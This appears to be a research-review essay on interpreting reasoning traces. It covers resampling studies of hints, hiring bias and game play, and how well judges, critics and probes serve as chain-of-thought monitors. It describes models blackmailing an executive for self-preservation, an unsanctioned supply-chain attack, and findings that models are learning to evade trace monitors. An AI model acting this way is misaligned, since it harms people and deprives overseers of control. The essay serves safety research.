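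Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the model still reasons about the question but the hint biases the many small choices that make up the trace. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

A little arithmetic shows how small shifts could have a large effect. Let V(s) be the chance that an unhinted rollout ends in the hinted answer after sentence s. If the hint changes the probability of writing s from P₀(s) to P₁(s), the expected change in value at that step is

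Σ [P₁(s) − P₀(s)] × V(s),

with the sum running over all possible next sentences. Suppose the unhinted model is equally likely to write either of two sentences, and 52% of its rollouts end in B after the first and 48% after the second. If the hint makes the first sentence three times as likely as the second, the chance of B rises by one percentage point on average. Forty such choices raise it by 40 points, although no sentence changes it by more than two.

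### How the choice of traces affects the result

Averaging over problems could hide sudden jumps in single traces. Macar and colleagues summarise the 40 questions by their median and interquartile range, but they also plot ten traces separately and describe the rise in single curves as gradual. With 100 rollouts per point, a jump of 0.3 between neighbouring sentences would be about four standard errors and would stand out, but a jump of 0.1 would not. They do not report how much of each trace's rise came from its largest step, so it is unknown how many traces rose suddenly instead.

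Every selected trace also ended in the hinted answer, so the curves would have to rise even if the hint had no effect. Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 35% of the time with it. Of every 35 hinted traces that end in B, as many as 20 might have ended there anyway. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the gradual rise comes from the hint and how much is typical of any trace that reaches that answer.

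Leaving out traces that mention the hint probably favours the diffuse view too, because it removes sentences such as "the professor says B, so I'll choose B", which could easily change the answer by themselves. The result therefore applies to hints that affect the answer without being mentioned in the trace.

### When the hint stays in the prompt

Du and colleagues left the hint in place during the rollouts and got a result that looks quite different. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 anecdotes from Scruples, a collection of posts in which people ask an online community whether they behaved badly. They chose the anecdotes where the community most clearly agreed that the poster was in the wrong. A second version of each prompt contained a cue, a sentence saying an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong.

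They sampled one response for each version, estimated the value after each step from 50 rollouts, and used their change-point method to look for consequential steps.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the cue | 37% | 95% |
| Responses with a consequential step | 58% | 15% |
| Share of steps that are consequential | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Average number of steps | 18.9 | 16.4 |

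In one anecdote, a man had insulted a colleague to stop her unwanted advances. The cued trace compares his intentions with the harm he caused, changes direction several times, and mentions the expert only near the end. The chance that the model would excuse the man was close to 1 at every step, so the sentence disclosing the expert's influence had almost no advantage, although a reader would probably take it for the turning point.

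The number of consequential steps falls about as much as we would expect given the cue's strength. The expected sum of squared changes in value is V₀(1 − V₀), where V₀ is the starting value. Averaged over the anecdotes, this is at most 0.23 if 37% of answers agree with the cue and at most 0.05 if 95% do, so when the cue is strong, sentences can change the value only slightly on average.

The pattern was similar for the 58 anecdotes where the cue changed the model's answer and the 37 where its answer without the cue already matched the cue. For the five where the model did not follow the cue, the two versions had about the same number of consequential steps, but five anecdotes are too few to support a conclusion.

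This looks like a decision made at once, but a transplant experiment could still show a gradual rise, because the two experiments measure value under different prompts. The percentages below are invented examples of the chance of answering B after part of a hinted trace that ends in B.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint removed | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Hint kept, if it settles the answer at once | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
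| Hint kept, if it nudges the model along the way | 35% | 52% | 78% | 100% |

A hinted model that has already settled on B may write a one-sided case for it, and each argument makes a model that wasn't given the hint more likely to answer B. The first row would then rise gradually even though the hinted model's answer was already settled. A gradual transplant curve shows that the bias is spread through the text, but not that the hinted model was undecided while writing it. The drop in "Wait" is ambiguous in the same way, since a model that has already settled on an answer may also write it less often.

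The strength of the hint helps separate the two cases. If a hint raises the rate of B only from 20% to 35%, the answer still depends on what the model writes next. Macar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hints like theirs fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which fits nudging better than an immediate decision. The cue in the Scruples test was much stronger, perhaps because a small model readily defers to an expert on a moral question it cannot check. Drawing rollouts from the same hinted prefixes with and without the hint would show which case an individual trace falls into.

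### What a model mentions about a job candidate

A candidate's name can bias a decision without appearing as a reason in the trace. Macar and colleagues studied this by asking Qwen3-8B whether a candidate for a mid-level IT job should get an interview. Each resume had four versions that differed only in the candidate's name, which was stereotypically that of a Black or White woman or man. They selected eight prompts on which the model's answers varied. On average, 46.3% of the answers favoured an interview.

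They drew 500 traces for each resume and name, and a single rollout from each sentence. One rollout reveals almost nothing about a sentence, so they pooled sentences across traces. For each resume, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and sorted the sentences into 32 clusters by meaning. The effect of a cluster C is

Effect(C) = mean of [P(yes | trace including s) − P(yes | trace just before s)] over the sentences s in C.

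Most of the effects were small, typically one to three percentage points even among the five strongest clusters in each direction. The most consistent effect came from sentences reminding the reader that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. These raised the interview rate for all eight resumes, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. For one resume, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points, the largest fall in the study.

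Some of the smaller effects are probably noise. A cluster with one sentence in each of a resume's 2,000 traces would have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Stating the candidate's name lowered the rate by 2.6 points for one resume and raised it by 1.5 for another. "So maybe he's overqualified" had a small positive effect for four resumes, although Macar and colleagues list talk of overqualification among the common reasons for rejection.

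Decisions differed most between Black women's names and White men's names. Clusters that raised the interview rate tended to appear more often for Black women's names than for White men's. The correlation was 0.25 (p = 0.004), so a cluster's effect on the interview rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how much its frequency differed between the two groups.

A value curve does not reveal such a bias. For example, suppose each trace contains either a favourable sentence, after which 80% of candidates get an interview, or an unfavourable one, after which 20% do.

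| | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the favourable sentence | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of an interview before the sentence | 56% | 50% |
| Advantage of the favourable sentence | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| Advantage of the unfavourable sentence | −0.36 | −0.30 |

The bias is six percentage points, and it is present before the model writes anything, because the value of the bare prompt already includes the name's effect on what the model will write. The average advantage is zero for both names, as the martingale property requires (for name A, 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0). The model could write each sentence about either candidate. The bias is in how often it writes each one, so finding the bias requires comparing many traces.

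Macar and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the bias passes through the text. It predicted each decision from the name and from which of 16 clusters appeared in the trace. On average, the clusters accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was significant for five of the eight resumes.

That percentage may be too high. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect is tiny because earlier text has already determined the outcome. If any of the 16 clusters contained sentences like this, they would seem to transmit the bias even if the name had influenced the decision in some other way. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that such percentages are also unstable when the total effect is small, and can exceed 100% or turn negative.

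### Beliefs and moves in a repeated game

Some decisions depend on an intermediate conclusion. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each 30 rounds long. In every round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies, and the model had to infer which one from the last ten rounds.

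After every sentence, the researchers made the model identify the opponent's strategy and choose a move. Its belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move. The belief settled at a median of 29% of the way through the trace against an opponent that always defects, and at 88% against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. The choice of move settled at a median of 98%.

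In one round against an opponent that always cooperates, the model reread the history several times, and its belief swung back and forth until about sentence 34. The probability of defecting then rose abruptly within about five sentences. The belief behind the move had formed over a much longer stretch, though the move alone would suggest a sudden decision. These measurements come from forced answers, so they do not show when the eventual move became likely.

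Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. Its probability of cooperating, the best move, fell from 0.71 before the trace to 0.35 after it. In one round, the model correctly and confidently identified tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. At sentence 67 it brought up one of its own earlier defections, and by sentence 75 it no longer held the correct belief.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong strategy, the model had named the right one earlier. This is less striking than it sounds, because the model was right before any reasoning in about half of all tit-for-tat rounds, and an answer that keeps changing among five options will often be right at some point.

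Mistakes also carried over from round to round. When the model defected, its tit-for-tat opponent defected in return, so the opponent began to look like one that always defects. The model's average belief that it was facing tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

The researchers also looked for ideas that the model never wrote down. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the model's activations make it more likely to write. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared among the top 20 candidates at some point but never in the trace. In a long text, a word can easily reach the top 20 at least once, and the researchers did not test whether suppressing these ideas would change the move.

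### Steps that act only through later steps

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a file viewer or a web browser, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to fix a numerical error. In one run, it opened a test file at turn 3, found the relevant constant, edited one line at turn 7 and passed the final tests. In another continuation from the same point, it opened the documentation instead and failed. According to the paper, one pair of random continuations cannot establish what the first action contributed.

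Opening a file changes no code. If the agent had made the same edit without opening the test file, the code would still have passed. The action can therefore have no direct effect on the result and a large total effect, because it changes what the agent does later. Mahale defines the two as follows:

- **Total effect:** the average outcome when one step changes and the agent chooses every later step again, minus the actual outcome.
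- **Direct effect:** the average outcome when that step changes and every later step stays as it was, minus the actual outcome.

The same distinction helps explain why a plan in a trace can matter a great deal under resampling but hardly at all when it is deleted from a finished trace. Resampling includes the plan's indirect effects, while deletion comes closer to measuring its direct effect.

Mahale uses a simulated chain of four steps, rather than a language model, to show that resampling can also give credit to a step that does nothing. Steps 0 and 2 have no effect. Step 1 retrieves information and gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Step 3 is a tool call that copies step 1's result 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the results from steps 1 and 3, which were both 1 in the run below. The last column adds each step's advantage for the same chain.

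| Step | Total effect, all later steps redrawn | Total effect, later randomness held fixed | Direct effect | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No effect | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| 2. No effect | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In the first column, step 0 looks as important as the retrieval because resampling from step 0 also redraws the retrieval. Advantage avoids this error by comparing the prefixes just before and just after each step. Holding the later randomness fixed also works here, but in about one run in ten it gives the retrieval an effect of exactly zero because its direct and indirect effects cancel.

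Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with the same problem by looking for a "point of commitment", the last step whose total effect is clearly different from zero. This rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and when Mahale applied it to 60 simulated runs, it always chose the tool call. Holding the later randomness fixed instead finds which step made the difference, and in 52 of those runs the retrieval had the largest effect. Shah also offers a way to divide credit among steps that work only in combination, which changing one step at a time cannot do.

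Direct effects are hard to measure in real agents because their runs soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the two runs had often reached different parts of the website. In those cases, repeating the original run's later actions in the altered run would make little sense.

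Reruns would diverge somewhat even without a change, because agents choose their actions partly at random. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this when it tests whether a different action would have prevented a failure. It restores the environment to its state before a step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the new action's, to exclude successes that a second attempt would have produced anyway.

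Indirect effects also make it hard to judge a step by its content. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document at a time from a search agent's results and replays the search from that point. It finds that how useful a document looks does not predict how much it causally helps the search over several steps. A document that does not answer the question may still contain a name that the agent needs for its next search.

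Most of this work concerns failed tasks. For harmful decisions, the most detailed resampling evidence still comes from the blackmail scenario, where the model plans its response in a single trace. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on.

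To find the step at which such an attack became likely, researchers would need to restore the environment's exact state at successive points in the run and generate rollouts from each. *ReplayRCA* can restore those states because its environments are deterministic. A test with live internet access is much harder to rewind because it involves websites and people the researchers don't control.

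## Can a monitor tell which sentences matter?

A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace to judge what the reasoning model is doing. If one sentence settles the outcome, the monitor has to find it among a hundred or more. If many sentences each contribute a little, the monitor has to add up signs that are too weak to notice separately. And if the model's answer is fixed before the text shows it, the monitor has to look inside the model to detect it in time. This lag is common. Across nine open-weight models, Li and colleagues found that an internal signal for the answer and its appearance in the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

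### Two doubts that read alike

Du and colleagues illustrate the first task with a trace on a competition geometry problem. At step 220 the model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decides to check again. At step 305 it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first sentence did not change the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

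A careful reader might give the second sentence more weight because it names a specific suspect. But neither sentence reveals what else the model might have written, and the advantage depends on that. Let π be the probability that the model writes this step, Q the value after it, and Q′ the average value after the alternatives. The value before the step is πQ + (1 − π)Q′, so the advantage is

A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′).

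Suppose a step is 0.5 better than its alternatives. Its advantage is 0.45 if the model writes it 10% of the time, but 0.025 if the model writes it 95% of the time. A reader who understood the mathematics perfectly could judge the step's quality correctly and still be wrong about its advantage, because the advantage also depends on how often the model writes the step.

### Judges and critics

To measure how well a reader can identify the steps that matter, Du and colleagues used four language models as judges: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each judge received a question, the reference answer, a whole response and one step from it, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The responses came from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. They compared the ratings with the consequential steps they had found by resampling, defined as steps that change the value by more than 0.1.

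Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 98.2% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in a list of the steps ranked by rating, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and a perfect one would score 1.

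Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. To estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, the researchers split the 50 rollouts at each prefix into two halves. They ranked the steps by the advantage estimated from one half and scored that ranking against labels from the other half, which gave about 0.6. This estimate is low, because a judge that knew the true advantages would do better than an estimate from 25 rollouts.

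The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had an average precision of 0.065 on the main benchmarks, about a ninth of the ceiling. At that rate, a reviewer would check about 15 flagged steps for each one that mattered. On AMC 23, a separate set of competition problems, it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling there. The smallest of the four judges scored 0.021 on the main benchmarks, so the much stronger models now available might do better than any of the four.

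Du and colleagues also trained critics to predict the resampled value at each prefix. The critics are the same four models with a numerical output in place of a written rating. The advantage is the difference between the predictions at neighbouring prefixes. The table covers the main benchmarks and AMC 23.

| | Responses with a wrong answer | Responses with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
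| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–72% | 8–29% |
| Noise ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 56–72% |

The critics reached about half the ceiling on wrong responses, but only 10% to 20% of it on right ones. On wrong responses, their few most confident flags were as reliable as the labels allow. The gap may be partly because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to recognise. But when the researchers measured progress towards the correct answer instead of the response's own answer, the critics did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones, relative to chance.

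Monitoring would be harder in ordinary use than it was for these judges and critics. The monitor would have no reference answer to determine which column of the table applied, and if it had to intervene while the model was writing, it could not read the rest of the response. Reasoning models are also harder to monitor. With thinking mode on, only about 0.5% of steps were consequential, and the critics scored 0.037 to 0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3.

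Larger critics did little better than small ones, and Du and colleagues suggest that the text may contain little usable information about a step's advantage. That seems plausible for a reader who has never seen the model's alternatives, but less clear for a critic trained on thousands of steps from the same model, which could have learned some of its habits.

### Reading importance from activations

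Nikankin and colleagues looked for the same kind of information inside the model, using their own definition of importance. They labelled a sentence important if it remained at the end of their search for the shortest sufficient subset of a trace, and removable if the search discarded it in the first round. They left out sentences discarded in later rounds. For each of their five models, they trained a probe to tell the two groups apart using the activations at each sentence.

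The probes were right at least 80% of the time on sets with equal numbers of important and removable sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from the full text, was right at most 60% of the time on 1,500 sentences per model and dataset. The probes had less text, because a model's activations at a sentence depend only on that sentence and what comes before it. A probe could therefore flag an important sentence as soon as the model had written it.

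The comparison favours the probe in other ways. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples. The judge also had to assess whether later sentences would lose their logical basis without the sentence, whereas the labels record whether the model could still answer correctly. These criteria can give different results because a model can often skip a step that a written proof needs.

Gemini also did badly when Nikankin and colleagues used it to guide the search. It first marked sentences as unnecessary, then ranked the rest for deletion. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, the remaining cores were 5 to 12 percentage points larger than those left by deleting sentences in random order. Perhaps removing the redundant-looking text first left the model with fewer alternative ways to reach the answer, so more of the remaining sentences became necessary.

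The information may still be in the text. A model computes its activations from the text, so a second model can read the same text and compute its own. Nikankin and colleagues tried this with every pair of their models. Probes trained on one model's activations predicted the labels of another model's sentences about as well as probes trained on that other model's activations. A monitor may therefore not need access to the reasoning model's internals if it can train a probe on its own activations. But a probe already trained on one model did not transfer well to another. When the researchers mapped one model's activations onto another's and reused the second model's probe, accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%.

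### Are the labels circular?

Nikankin and colleagues chose which sentences to delete partly by measuring influence inside the model. A probe that reads the same model's activations might therefore have learned to reproduce this influence ranking rather than to predict whether the model can do without a sentence.

In one control, probes trained on random labels scored 50%, as expected. In the other, probes trained on labels from a search in random order, which doesn't use the influence ranking, scored 74.9% to 82.6%. These scores were within three points of the original ones on HARP and two to six points lower on MATH-500. Most of the probes' accuracy therefore does not depend on the ranking, though it may have helped a little on MATH-500.

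Neither control rules out the possibility that the probes rely partly on identifying which trace a sentence comes from. The researchers split the data by sentence, so sentences from the same trace could appear in both the training and test sets. Some traces contain mostly removable sentences and others mostly important ones, so a probe could beat chance by identifying the trace alone. Random labels would not expose this shortcut, because they remove the differences between traces, and labels from the random-order search would preserve it. Probes on an untrained, randomly initialised model also scored above chance, so simple properties of the text account for some of the accuracy. Testing the probes on new traces would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from identifying the trace.

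A detector with 80% accuracy would also be much less useful for finding rare turning points. Suppose 18 of 1,000 steps are consequential, and the detector classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would find about 14 of the 18 but wrongly flag about 196 of the other 982, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

### Forty shifts of one point

All of these methods look for sentences that stand out, but if the diffuse view is right, there may be none. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, every step changed the value by 0.05, yet their method found a consequential step in only 0.22% of the curves. That result is correct by their definition, but even a critic that learned to identify consequential steps perfectly would miss an influence that came entirely from smaller changes.

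Suppose a hint biases a model towards answer B, and a monitor applies transplant resampling, the method that revealed nudged reasoning, after every sentence. Over 40 sentences of a longer trace, the chance of B rises from 30% to 70%, one percentage point per sentence. An alarm that goes off when a single sentence adds ten points would miss this rise, but one that goes off when the total increase reaches 20 points would catch it after 20 of these sentences.

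The running total is also less affected by sampling noise. With 100 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of a difference between two estimates is about seven points, so the per-sentence alarm would go off about three times in a 40-sentence stretch where nothing happens. The running total is the latest estimate minus the first, so its standard error stays at seven points however many sentences lie between them. Noise would set off its 20-point alarm in about one such stretch in twenty.

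This takes 4,100 rollouts for 40 sentences, which is too much compute for most monitoring. A monitor could use less compute by having a judge score each sentence and adding up the scores, but the errors would add up too. If each score has an independent error of five points, the total after 40 sentences has an error of about 32 points, nearly as large as the effect. A judge that consistently overestimates by one point per sentence would report a rise of 40 points in a trace with no bias. When Du and colleagues had their judges estimate the value before and after each step, the differences identified consequential steps no better than chance.

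Even perfect measurements produce false alarms, because the value also rises in traces without a hint. If the model answers B in 30% of these traces, and the value moves in small steps, every trace that ends in B must pass 50%. Half of the traces that reach 50% end in B, so 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of ordinary traces reach it and set off the 20-point alarm. The alarm works much better for outcomes that are normally rare. If a model sabotages its task in 1% of ordinary traces, the value climbs from 1% to 21% in at most 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%, of them.

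For common outcomes, the monitor could average over many traces. Without a hint the average change is zero, so a consistent rise reveals the bias. But with that many traces, the monitor could detect the bias without reading them, by comparing how often the model answers B with and without the hint.

A false alarm also takes longer to check when it comes from the running total, because the reviewer has to examine twenty or more sentences, possibly none of which looks wrong. A per-sentence alarm points to one place, so a reviewer can check it quickly. Such checks would be frequent, though, because even a perfect alarm would go off about once per response on the mathematics problems that Du and colleagues studied with thinking mode off. If the monitor stops the model automatically instead of calling a reviewer, either kind of false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

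### Does a monitor need to rank sentences?

Much of the case for monitoring does not depend on finding the decisive sentence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose reading traces for "the intent to misbehave" and accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI, following *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), defines monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. None of these tasks requires ranking sentences by importance.

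A sentence can reveal a plan without having influenced it. In the Scruples experiment, the late sentence about the expert had almost no advantage, but readers could still learn from it what had influenced the model. Similarly, if a model wrote "I will threaten Kyle" after it had effectively decided to, the sentence would still reveal the plan. The judges' poor scores therefore do not show that monitors are bad at detecting misconduct.

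This answer works only if the intent appears in the text. Nudged reasoning may not show any, because each sentence can look like an ordinary consideration.

Finding a bad intention also doesn't explain the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, a monitor could have warned of the blackmail by flagging the statements about survival, even though those statements had little measurable effect on it. A developer who thought they caused the blackmail might train the model to stop writing them and leave the behaviour unchanged. Ranking sentences by importance therefore matters more for investigating an incident than for detecting one.

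### How much longer will the text be informative?

Models can evade a monitor that reads for intent if they can reason without writing, or if they can control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of control as a safeguard. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also reported that better text prediction in the base model and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI calls control and reasoning without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

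The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

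According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it does not measure how often models omit things in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

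The first result matters most for decisions made before the trace. Du and colleagues cite earlier work which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. As models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, fewer tasks will require a trace. A model that doesn't need a trace may still write a faithful one, but the difficulty of the task no longer forces it to.

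Training may be able to slow this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. It uses no labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The stage improved monitorability in all three models tested whose traces had become harder to monitor, for instance because training had compressed them. In models with undamaged traces, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

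However, the reward applies to the whole trace. A trace with a plainly stated conclusion at the end could earn it, and that conclusion would help a monitor predict the response but not find the sentences that led to it. When the question alone determines the answer, no trace can add information about which answer the model will give.

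## Where should an intervention act?

If one sentence decides the outcome, a developer who wants a different outcome should change that sentence. If influence is diffuse, weak pressure along the whole trace can have a large effect, while changing any one sentence does little. Suppose a model gives the desired answer half the time. In the pivotal case, a single sentence moves the probability of that answer to 1 or 0. In the diffuse case, each sentence raises or lowers the probability by 0.05, with equal chance, until it reaches 1 or 0. The table shows how often the model gives the desired answer after each intervention.

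| Intervention | Pivotal | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better option at one sentence | 100% | 55% |
| Make the better option 60% likely at one sentence | 60% | 51% |
| Make the better option 60% likely at every sentence | 60% | 98% |

The 98% is the probability that a random walk starting ten steps from either end reaches 1 first, which is 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)¹⁰) = 0.98. A diffuse process is therefore easy to influence, as nudged reasoning suggests, but only by acting in many places.

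If the question almost settles the answer, the model will rarely write a sentence that makes that answer much less likely. Suppose V₀ is 0.98 and the model writes, with probability π, a sentence that lowers the value to v. The value after any other sentence is at most 1, so π(1 − v) is at most 0.02. A sentence that lowers the value to 0.5 therefore has a probability of at most 4%. A developer could search for such a rare sentence, insert one the model would not write, or act before the trace by changing the prompt, the training or the activations, as in the tool-calling experiments.

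### Adding a doubt to a blackmail trace

Macar and colleagues tested whether one added sentence could deter a model from exposing someone's private information in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences suggested an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question, for example "But is that ethical?"

Some of the off-policy sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers kept the trace up to the chosen point, had the model write a batch of possible next sentences, and selected those with the intended meaning.

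The off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and lowered the rates by up to 100% for some targets, though the reductions were typically smaller.

The researchers also classified how the plan changed in the 128 characters after each insertion, compared with the 128 before it.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged only: blackmail | Acknowledged only: whistleblowing | Plan shifts: blackmail | Plan shifts: whistleblowing |
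|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the plan almost as often as resampled ones, so these local shifts cannot explain the large difference in outcomes. A shift can also be in the wrong direction. In one example, the model was considering Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to exploiting his affair, which counted as a plan shift. In other cases, the model may have briefly changed its plan and then returned to the original, as resilient ideas return after a deletion.

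The comparison may favour resampling. Handwritten doubts can be inserted anywhere, but resampling yields a doubt only where the model might express it, and the model may be less settled on blackmail at those points. Testing all four sources only at points where resampling produced a suitable sentence would remove this difference.

Drawing a new sentence from the model does not seem to be enough by itself to change the blackmail rate, because resampled statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. This control is limited, though, because such statements would presumably encourage blackmail, and if the rate was already high, it had little room to rise.

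The local results were different on MATH problems, where handwritten sentences had no effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, and shifted the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The advantage of on-policy text may therefore hold only for certain tasks.

### Why off-policy sentences fail

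A sentence that researchers write and insert into a trace often doesn't refer to anything definite. In one trace, the model noted that only Kyle could start the wipe, and the researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. In another trace, where the doubt came from resampling, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, then wrote "However, that's speculative" and moved on to emailing the board. This doubt was about a particular idea, so it gave the model a reason to drop the idea.

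Macar and colleagues found that inserted sentences had less effect than resampled ones, even when an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities wrote them to be more probable.

The model might instead recognise that someone has altered its trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. They altered half of the traces and warned the models that a trace might have been changed. The models were generally only modestly better than chance at identifying altered traces, and no better than chance in early tests without a warning.

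When the models were told that a step had been inserted, deleted or paraphrased, insertions were the only changes they could often locate. The inserted steps were irrelevant to the problem, and the models found them in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The doubts in the blackmail traces were at least loosely relevant, so deliberate detection probably doesn't explain their weak effect. A model can still give little weight to a sentence that fits badly, even if it can't identify it when asked.

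An edit can also fail because the surrounding text still supports the original decision. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed whether a file was described as locked in the finished reasoning of two agents. The edit shifted an internal readout of the file's state towards the new value. But it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one of 42 pairs of traces for Qwen3-8B and in none of 30 for Qwen3.5-9B. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but still contained the conclusion that the agent should not touch it. The researchers made the edit after the model had written its plan, so the conclusion drawn from the old fact remained.

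Text from outside the model can change what it does when that text replaces the whole chain of reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot controller that writes a chain of reasoning before it acts. Corrupting the controller's instruction made it fail more often. Replacing the whole chain with a correct one recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, even though the instruction was still corrupted.

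These results weaken the evidence from older studies that edited traces by hand and found little effect. A model may ignore an inserted sentence that fits badly and still depend on the reasoning it wrote itself. Macar and colleagues list the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues among those that used such edits, but its early-answering test avoids this problem because it cuts the trace short. Off-policy text can also have a large effect. Cox and colleagues inserted subtle errors and changed more than half of the answers on one task. The size of an artificial edit's effect therefore doesn't show how much a sentence matters when the model writes normally.

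### Does the position matter?

Macar and colleagues first inserted sentences at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance. They then repeated the blackmail test at random positions and found a qualitatively similar pattern, with resampled sentences again having more effect than off-policy ones.

On the pivotal view, intervening at the few decisive sentences should work much better than intervening elsewhere. The similar results at random positions therefore count against that view, but only weakly. The researchers compare how the methods rank and do not report how much larger the effects were at the five important positions. Those five may also have mattered little more than other positions, since ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all kinds of sentence in this scenario and sampling noise could have put some positions in the top five.

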